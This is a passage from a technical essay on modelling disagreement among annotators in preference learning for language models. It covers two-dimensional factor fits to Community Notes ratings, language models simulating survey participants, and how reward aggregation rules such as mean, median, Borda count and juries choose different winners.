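| Dimensions | Typical error on held-out ratings | Squared error removed, compared with intercepts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | – |
| 1 | 0.309 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.289 | 41% |

A second dimension clearly helps, and a third adds almost nothing. The second helped in all five random splits. The held-out data were individual ratings, so every rater and note also appeared in the training data. The result therefore applies to known notes and does not show how well a new note could be placed from its text.

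They also shuffled the rating values among the existing pairs of raters and notes, which destroyed any link between people and their opinions. The second dimension then stopped improving predictions, but it still accounted for half of the variance in the note factors. A three-dimensional fit to the real data split the variance 36%, 33% and 31%, so an analyst who chose the number of dimensions by their share of the variance would have kept the third one for no good reason.

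### What the two dimensions track

To interpret the dimensions, Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten topics by keyword. Notes on immigration and elections were the most divided on the first axis, and notes on scams and cryptocurrency the least. Andreou and Sirivianos read this axis as left against right. A study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti supports that reading. It compared X's own one-dimensional factor with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the factor aligned with a left–right scale.

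The second axis is harder to interpret. Notes on COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest from zero on it, and notes on immigration lie close to zero. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. That fits the topics, but they did not measure trust directly. Raters' positions on this axis also vary somewhat with the region, country or language group X assigns them to.

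A linear factor model can find a second axis even when people differ on only one. For example, if centrists like a moderate note that both extremes dislike, approval rises and then falls along the first axis, and the model needs another dimension to fit it. Raters' positions on the second axis would then depend on the square of their positions on the first. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, the correlation between second-axis position and this square is 0.26. Together, the square and differences in generosity explain only 9.6% of the variance on the second axis.

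The best evidence that the extra dimension describes people comes from a test across topics. Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes on COVID and Ukraine, estimated rater positions from the other eight topics, and held those positions fixed. They then fitted the factors of the removed notes to half of those notes' ratings and predicted the other half. For COVID, one dimension reduced the typical error from 0.384 to 0.335, and a second reduced it to 0.271. The results for Ukraine were similar. When they shuffled the raters' second coordinates, the improvement from the second dimension disappeared.

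So people who agreed with each other about unrelated subjects also agreed about these notes, in a way that left–right position alone didn't capture. It is much less certain that this second dimension is trust in institutions, because the second axis from the test correlated only weakly with both axes of the main fit, with an absolute value of about 0.26 in each case.

Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions form two clusters on the political axis but spread out continuously on the other. Among all raters, shrinkage blurs the two political clusters into a single peak, so an analyst who looked only at the full distribution could miss them.

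### What a single axis leaves out

Some notes barely divide raters by politics but divide them on the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos took the least politically divisive fifth of notes with at least 100 ratings and sorted them by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the nearest fifth and 11.7% of the furthest fifth.

Such notes have low intercepts in both the one-dimensional and the two-dimensional fit, so the one-dimensional model doesn't explain this gap, and adding a dimension without changing the rule wouldn't get them published. The one-dimensional fit does miss that people at one end of the second axis like these notes, and instead treats them as slightly worse than average for everyone. A reward model with too few dimensions could make the same mistake with a response that one group of annotators strongly prefers.

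A low publication rate can also come from a shortage of raters, even when readers like the notes. Greek-script notes have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. If they had the same distribution of ratings per note as the whole dataset, X would publish about 11.7% of them. Preference datasets have far fewer labels per response, so analysts should be even more careful about reading a middling intercept as middling quality.

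The model and the tests can be applied to an assistant's responses almost unchanged, but the left–right axis probably won't appear except on political prompts. Even among Community Notes, which correct posts that someone thought misleading, the average distance from zero on the political axis is 0.53 for immigration and 0.27 for scams. Raters on X also choose which notes to rate, which may attract people with strong views, whereas annotators usually label whatever they are given. There are also far more ratings on X than labels in any of the preference datasets described earlier, and a second dimension of the same strength could easily go undetected in a dataset with 200,000 labels.

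### Choices between policy proposals

The evidence on short records is less encouraging in a study of policy proposals. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used pairwise choices from volunteers on online participation platforms. Their main samples had 20 choices per person, from 1,991 Chileans comparing 90 proposals, 843 French people comparing 120, and 434 Brazilians comparing 67.

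They fitted a neural network called DYNAMAP, for which they have a patent pending. It places people and proposals in a two-dimensional square and computes the squared distance between a person and a proposal along each dimension. A small network then turns these distances into a predicted choice. Unlike an ideal-point model, it doesn't require people to prefer the nearer proposal, so a person's coordinates aren't necessarily the place whose proposals they like best.

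The human coordinates contained some political information. Adding them to age, sex and region raised accuracy from 51.6% to 67.4% in predicting whether 347 held-out Chileans had placed themselves on the left or the right. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 57.3% of the time.

But the coordinates didn't improve predictions of the choices themselves. The table gives accuracy on the last two choices of each Chilean participant, after training on the first 18.

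| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% |
| Proposal popularity, from a pooled Bradley-Terry model | 67.9% |
| Proposals and the participants' demographics | 68.7% |
| Two-dimensional human space | 66.2% |

A model without positions did slightly better than one with them, even though the proposals were openly political. Short records are a likely reason. With 18 choices and a slope of 1, the earlier precision formula gives a standard error of at least 0.47 for a single coordinate, and DYNAMAP must estimate two. Its flexible choice rule may also need more data than a simple factor model. The positions may still have improved the predicted probabilities in ways that accuracy doesn't capture, but the comparison shows that people's positions can correlate with their politics without helping much to predict their choices.

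This finding probably carries over to preference labels, since many annotators have records of similar length. Many people saw the same 90 proposals, so the task would be even harder with a new set of responses for each prompt.

### Language models in place of the participants

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then asked language models to make the same choices. Each prompt gave a participant's age, sex and numerical left–right position, followed by the two proposals. For Chile, they tested nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families at three temperatures (settings for how random the output is). The models agreed with the participant described in the prompt on 51.0–57.1% of choices.

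To compare the simulated participants with the human ones, the researchers fitted a separate space to each model's choices. They rotated, shifted and rescaled the proposals' positions in that space to match those in the human space as closely as possible, then applied the same changes to the simulated participants' positions. The variance of the simulated participants' positions was 0.4–6.2% of the human variance in Chile. Averaged over four versions of the prompt, it was 8.6–10.5% in France and 2.5–4.3% in Brazil. For the main models in each country, it was below the human variance in all 270 comparisons with different random starts.

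Those percentages probably exaggerate the compression, because this kind of alignment shrinks a space that doesn't match its target. Suppose the two proposal layouts have the same size but a correlation of only 0.25 after the best rotation. The least-squares scale factor is then 0.25, which reduces every variance to 0.25², or about 6%, of its original value, even if the simulated participants were originally as spread out as the real ones. For two unrelated random layouts of 90 proposals, the same procedure would leave about 1.7% of the variance on average.

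In Chile, the model and human layouts of the proposals matched poorly, since the distances between proposals in the two spaces correlated at only 0.02–0.14. A fairer test would first scale the two layouts to the same overall size. Researchers could also align the spaces of two random halves of the human sample to see how much variance the procedure removes when both spaces come from people.

Some compression would be unsurprising anyway, because the 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and political position. At temperature zero, two simulated people with the same profile must give the same answer to the same pair, whereas two real people may differ because of their jobs, families or experience. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge this limit. Their results are good evidence that these short profiles don't reproduce the people behind them, but not a reliable estimate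 of how much narrower the models' preferences are.

### How the prompt changed the politics

Swapping the order of the two proposals, which shouldn't matter, also changed 12.3–31.2% of the models' choices across the main models, countries and prompts. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then added a short note to the political scale saying which end meant extreme left and which meant extreme right. They tested this only on Qwen3-32B, which they had chosen after seeing the earlier results.

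They measured political division separately from the two-dimensional space. For each proposal, they took the difference in popularity between people on the right and people on the left, then correlated these differences between humans and the model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same proposals divided both populations in the same proportions. The first two columns below average over the two proposal orders, and the last two use only the original order.

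| Country | Choices changed by the explanation | Gain in agreement with people | Correlation of political divisions | Participant variance, as a share of human variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 28.1% | 4.2 points | −0.44 to 0.41 | 6.2% to 1.6% |
| France | 20.5% | 3.1 points | 0.49 to 0.83 | 10.3% to 28.1% |
| Brazil | 22.4% | 3.7 points | 0.41 to 0.77 | 3.1% to 18.5% |

Without the explanation, the Chilean simulation had its political divisions partly backwards, probably because the model misread a bare number such as 3/10. An analyst who checked only whether left and right profiles were separable would have missed this, because the coordinates from that simulation identified a person's side with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for the human coordinates. The model followed the political label much more consistently than real people's choices follow their politics.

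Proposal order can also inflate the gains in agreement. The French and Brazilian files list the chosen proposal first, the same storage habit that can turn every preference label into a yea, so a model that picks the first option more often will appear to agree more with people. In France, the explanation raised agreement by 12.1 points in the original order but lowered it by 6.0 points when the proposals were swapped, so most of the apparent gain came from the position of the chosen proposal.

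This result is a reason for reward modellers not to fill an empty vote matrix with labels from a model playing different annotators. The fitted positions could look like a neat political spectrum while mostly reflecting one line of the prompt. The result comes from short profiles, open-weight models and political proposals, so it doesn't rule out better simulations based on an annotator's earlier choices. Anyone who tries such a simulation should swap the order of the responses and compare the fitted positions with those of real annotators who labelled the same pairs.

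### Labels on language-model responses

Fits to labels on text written by language models have produced much less that can be interpreted. The PAL and LoRe results in the previous section show how well a model predicts choices, but not whether its dimensions track politics, style or reliability.

Raj's rating lines for PRISM show more about how people differ, but they also partly reflect who scores everything high or low. Community Notes models this tendency with a separate term, the rater intercept, and forced choices remove its effect.

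I suspect the main dimension in an ordinary preference dataset would track length or detail, because verbosity often contributed to disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An analyst could check this with the cross-topic test from Community Notes, by estimating annotators' positions only from non-political prompts and testing whether those fixed positions help predict choices on political ones. A preference for short answers should carry over, but a political viewpoint would be hard to learn from questions about cooking or code. Repeating the test with responses edited to the same length would show how much of the prediction came from length.

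The survey by Zhang and colleagues may be the best dataset for trying this, if its 60 prompts cover enough subjects. Estimates of individual positions would be rough, because each person answered only 20 prompts, but estimates of the responses' slopes would be precise. The analyst should again compare the result with reliability slopes alone, in case annotators' carefulness is all that carries over between topics.

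## Turning positions into a reward

A fitted ideal-point model can score a response according to any annotator's position. Training a language model usually requires a single score, so the developer has to decide whose position to use or how to combine several. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the choice between preserving disagreement and averaging it out as one of the basic design decisions in RLHF, and notes that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all.

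### The main options

A developer can give each user a personal reward instead of combining users' positions into one. In the linear factor model this reward is c + xλ, where x is the user's position. It follows each user's own taste, but each user has to supply enough labels to estimate x, and a new user starts with a reward that reflects someone else's taste. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also warns that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

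If everyone gets the same assistant, the developer can score responses from one position, such as the mean, x̄. In the linear factor model, this is equivalent to averaging everyone's rewards, since both give c + x̄λ. People far from the centre shift the mean more than people near it, which favours groups with strong tastes.

A reward based on the median annotator's position follows the majority's preferences in a one-dimensional linear factor model. In this model, the annotators who prefer A to B all lie on the same side of the cutpoint. If the median annotator is among them, so is at least half the population, and A wins a majority vote if nobody errs, however far away the other annotators lie. In two or more dimensions, usually no single position agrees with the majority on every pair.

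Before taking a mean or median, the developer can reweight annotators to match the intended users. This helps groups with few annotators, provided those annotators are typical of their group.

Ranking responses by valence (c) alone still favours the tastes of annotators positioned at zero, because c, like the intercept in Community Notes, depends on where zero is set.

Finally, the developer can keep separate rewards, for example one for each cluster of annotators. This protects minority tastes, but someone still has to decide which reward to use for each answer.

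### One example, several winners

Suppose 60% of annotators stand at −1 and 40% at +1, and a prompt has three equally good responses, at −1, 0 and +1. If nobody errs, the 60% at −1 choose the response at −1 over either alternative, so it wins every majority vote.

The table shows the responses' scores under several other methods. The bell-shaped curve uses β = 1 and w = 1. Each group of three scores is for the responses at −1, 0 and +1, in that order.

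| Reward | Quadratic scores | Winner | Bell-shaped scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all annotators | −1.6, −1.0, −2.4 | 0 | 0.65, 0.61, 0.48 | −1 |
| From the mean position, −0.2 | −0.64, −0.04, −1.44 | 0 | 0.73, 0.98, 0.49 | 0 |
| From the median position, −1 | 0, −1, −4 | −1 | 1, 0.61, 0.14 | −1 |
| Average with both groups weighted equally | −2, −1, −2 | 0 | 0.57, 0.61, 0.57 | 0 |
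| Valence alone | Equal | None | Equal | None |

In the top row, the choice depends on the utility curve. Choosing −1 over 0 doubles the response's distance from the minority, from one unit to two. Under quadratic utility, this quadruples the minority's loss. Under the bell-shaped curve, it multiplies the loss by only about 2.2, and the majority's gain outweighs the minority's added loss. The two curves lead to different choices when the left-hand group makes up between about 55% and 75% of annotators.

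The second row shows that scoring responses from the annotators' mean position is unsafe when utility is bell-shaped. No annotator is at the mean of −0.2, and scoring from there selects a different response than averaging utility over the real annotators does.

Errors also affect the vote. If nobody erred, −1 would beat 0 by 60–40. With quadratic utility and unit logistic noise, left-hand annotators choose −1 over 0 about 73% of the time and right-hand annotators about 5%, so −1 gets only about 46% of the pooled labels. With the bell-shaped curve and β raised to 2.54, left-hand annotators still choose −1 73% of the time, but right-hand annotators choose it 23% of the time, so −1 gets 53%.

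Many labels from the right-hand group would distinguish these cases, but if ten people label the pair, only about four come from that group. The chance that none of the four chooses −1 is 82% under the quadratic curve and 35% under the bell-shaped one, so seeing no such choice would be only weak evidence for the quadratic curve. The choice of utility curve can therefore determine which response gets the higher reward, even though the labels identify the curve poorly.

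*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that further training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Under the quadratic average, the reward for 0 is 0.6 higher than the reward for −1. If the original model produces both equally often, a policy that weights each response by exp(reward) produces 0 about 1.8 times as often as −1. If training multiplies the reward by ten, the ratio is about 400.

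### Whether a unit means the same to everyone

Averaging also assumes that one unit of distance means the same to every annotator. If the penalty on squared distance is more than twice as large for annotators on the left as for those on the right, position −1 scores highest under the quadratic average instead of position 0.

An old objection in economics to such comparisons is that choices show what one person prefers but not how one person's gain compares with another's loss. An ideal-point model measures each annotator's preferences relative to that annotator's own errors, so someone who always makes the same choice may care deeply about the difference or may just be careful. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* notes the same ambiguity in personal reward models, where the overall size of a person's weights acts as a measure of consistency.

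Reliability slopes don't resolve this. Leaving them in the rewards before averaging gives consistent annotators more influence, while removing them assumes that all annotators care equally. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators were systematically more permissive when judging harm, so giving consistent annotators more weight would make the reward stricter. That would correct the reward if the inconsistent annotators were careless, but bias it if they were unsure about borderline requests.

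Liu and colleagues add that models usually give each person a single consistency parameter for all contexts. An annotator may be consistent about code and erratic about politics, so the units of even one person's scale may change between prompts.

Some rules fail even if everyone's units are comparable, because the labels don't determine the zero point of each person's rewards. One such rule picks the response whose worst-off group does best. In the example, with quadratic utility, it picks the response at 0. Adding 10 to all the left-hand group's rewards changes none of that group's choices, but it makes the right-hand group the worse-off one for every response, so the rule picks +1. Adding 10 to the right-hand group's rewards instead makes the rule pick −1.

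Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak conditions, a rule avoids this problem only if it is a weighted sum of people's rewards plus a constant. They recommend equal weights as the default but acknowledge that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their result doesn't answer the objection about units, because their model gives all users the same choice curve.

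### What pooled labels optimise

A developer who fits one Bradley-Terry reward to everybody's labels, without estimating annotators' positions, still combines their preferences by Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds even when the labels depend on things the model can't see, such as who gave them. When choices contain no errors, Borda count in effect replaces a person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses. A response that a minority needs badly may then count for little more than one the minority slightly prefers.

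Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, mildly inconveniences the majority and greatly helps the minority. The average benefit is positive, but most labels go against including the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. They also acknowledge that a rule that weights preferences by intensity can cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

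They also give a condition under which the pooled reward does rank responses by average utility. People's deviations from the average must be independent between responses and have the same distribution for each. Differences in taste generally break this condition. In the example above, all annotators get the same utility from the response at 0 but disagree strongly about the one at −1.

Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. If annotators make no errors, the response at −1 in the example wins 60% of its comparisons and the one at 0 wins 50%. Adding a response at 2.5 changes the winner, even though no annotator likes the new response best. Everyone prefers 0 to 2.5, but right-hand annotators prefer 2.5 to −1. The response at 0 therefore wins 67% of its comparisons on average, while −1 still wins 60%.

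Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a reward for each political group from its answers, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers, but they show that reversals don't require contrived preferences.

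The distortion can also favour compromise. In their example about summaries, one group strongly prefers long ones, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Average reward favours the extremes, while Borda count narrowly favours medium length.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far training methods fall short of the best average utility a model could reach without moving too far from its starting point. In its setup, direct preference optimisation has the same shortfall as RLHF, so skipping the separate reward model doesn't reduce it.

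The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give any response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer. It constructs cases in which every voter prefers A to B, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward ranks B higher. Averaging personal rewards can't produce this failure, because if A has the higher reward for everyone, it also has the higher average.

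Changing the training loss changes the voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss follows the majority when training on a single pair, and behaves like Borda count only when many pairs share one reward. They design losses that approximate Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins, and Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons.

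But a single reward cannot always reproduce pooled preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example of a cycle, in which two thirds of labels favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. A richer text representation can make the fit worse in such cases because it exposes more cycles by separating responses that a coarser one would treat as identical.

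### Why anonymous labels can't reveal the average

Changing the loss can't recover information that anonymous labels lack. Suppose 46% of these labels favour −1 over 0. The population in the example produces this share with quadratic utility, and its average reward is higher for 0. A different population, in which 30% of annotators choose −1 99% of the time and the other 70% choose it 23% of the time, would produce the same share, but its average log-odds favour −1 by about 0.5. Even an unlimited number of anonymous labels would not show which population produced them.

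Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous, error-free comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous choice curve.

Additional assumptions can get around this. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if people's utilities are symmetrically distributed around the average, the majority on each pair favours the response with the higher average utility. Its method therefore trains the reward to favour the response the majority prefers, regardless of the size of the majority. On labels from simulated people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

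The standard method does worse because it gives less weight to people with decisive preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that when differences between responses follow a normal distribution, each person's weight is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of their choice. If 70% of people prefer A by one unit and 30% prefer B by a hundred, about 51% of the pooled labels still favour A.

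An analyst can check the symmetry assumption by inspecting the distribution of positions from an ideal-point fit, because utilities in a one-dimensional linear factor model are symmetric when positions are. The 60–40 split fails this check. Without errors, the majority picks −1, although 0 has the higher average quadratic utility.

### How much annotator information helps

Two labels per annotator can show that people differ. Suppose each annotator judges −1 against 0 twice, with independent errors. In the original 60–40 population, 32% would choose −1 both times, compared with 21% if everyone had the same 46% probability of choosing it.

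*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Repeated labels from the same annotator make it possible to separate lasting disagreement from passing noise. Letting annotators abstain identifies how often people have no clear preference, which forced choices hide.

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then approximately correct direct preference optimisation for that variation. Annotators would choose −1 twice 33% of the time in the 30–70 population and 32% of the time in the original population, almost the same rate, although the averages favour different responses. A third repeat separates the populations better, because annotators would choose −1 all three times 30% of the time in the 30–70 population and 23% of the time in the original.

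The number of repeats a developer needs depends on how close the averages are. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that with a simple method, this number grows with the inverse square of the gap. With their better methods it grows only logarithmically, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. One randomised version needs only a constant number on average. They assume the same noise level for all users, so the objection about units applies here too.

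People who see a pair again may also remember their earlier answer, which would make random noise look like a stable preference. An ideal-point model doesn't need exact repeats because it predicts an annotator's choice on one pair from their choices on others. It can therefore extract more information from ordinary labels, but its results depend on the chosen utility curve.

Response times could help even when labels are anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. People with strong preferences tend to decide quickly. Choices and times together identify the population's average preference if everyone has the same boundary. Hurried annotators would break that assumption because they decide on less evidence, which makes their preferences look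 stronger.

If every type of user labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can recover the best policy exactly from only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because the log-odds of unanimous agreement on one response rather than the other equal the sum of everyone's reward differences. In the example, a panel of three left-hand and two right-hand annotators is about 20 times as likely to agree on 0 as on −1, but fewer than 2% of such panels would agree on either. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this direct kind must discard disagreements to find the right policy.

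One proposal is to learn a reward for each type of annotator, average these rewards, and relabel the data using the average. This uses all the labels. Ideal-point models are one way to learn the individual rewards.

### Juries of personal reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* replaces averaging with a vote. It first fits a personal reward for each annotator, as LoRe does, but allows negative weights. The assistant then generates several candidate answers to each question, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people and fits only their weights, keeping the shared reward functions fixed.

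Jurors submit rankings, so multiplying all of a juror's rewards by a constant doesn't change their ballot. The jury therefore needs no common unit of reward, but its choice doesn't reflect how much the losing side minds. Jurors also make no random errors, so a jury that mirrors the 60–40 population picks −1 under either utility curve, whereas the noisy pooled labels favour 0 under quadratic utility.

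The published test used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The researcher set each century's typical weights by hand on six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity. Rewards fitted to the simulated choices ordered 86–91% of response pairs correctly. The test was favourable because the fitted model used the same six dimensions that had generated the choices.

Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules: plurality, Borda count, Copeland's rule and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. For juries drawn from one century, all four rules picked the same response in seven of nine cases. For juries that mixed the centuries, they agreed in one of three. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting picked one response, while Borda count and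 Copeland's rule picked another. The rules disagreed more often for mixed juries, which is when a developer would most want a jury, but a dozen cases with invented values can't show how often the rules would disagree on real annotators' votes.

The result also depends on who is on the jury. Across 200 random draws of mixed juries on marriage, the most frequent winner under instant-runoff voting won only 41% of the time. In the 60–40 example, about one in ten random juries of 30 would have a right-hand majority and pick +1, which has the lowest average utility under both curves. A larger jury, or one with fixed shares for each group, would reduce this risk.

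### Keeping disagreement without identities

Some methods preserve disagreement even when the data doesn't record who gave which label. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of utilities for each response, then score the response by a low percentile of that distribution. This gives more weight to the people or criteria least favourable to the response. They trained the model on HH's mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested it on pairs of safe and harmful responses to prompts designed to defeat safety training. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 13% for the low-percentile score. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

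*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead trains a small set of rewards, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the rewards that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the error-free example, a set of two rewards would be calibrated if one had weight 0.6 and gave higher scores to responses further left, and the other had weight 0.4 and gave higher scores to those further right. The method needs several labels per pair to estimate the shares, so it can't use PRISM, but it doesn't need annotator IDs.

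The method adds rewards one at a time. It trains each new reward on the gap between the observed shares and those the existing set predicts, then readjusts all the weights. The researchers prove that on the order of 1/ε rewards are enough to reach an average squared error of ε, though finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable.

They trained sets of eight rewards on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, TL;DR and the simulated PersonalLLM data. On held-out prompts, two to four rewards were enough to get a lower error than any single reward could achieve. But this comparison treats a single reward as predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scoring response, so its squared error is at least 0.16 on a pair where preferences split 60–40. A Bradley-Terry model with a single reward could predict the 60% exactly, so the result doesn't show that the rewards correspond to real differences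 between people.

With such a set, a developer can have the assistant show answers from several rewards or combine them into one, match a reward to the user's stated preference, or pick a reward at random in proportion to its weight.

However, many different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A calibrated set could match either population, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and half the annotators' favourite in the second. A developer who plans to show people their favourite answers would need full rankings, or labels linked to the people who gave them.
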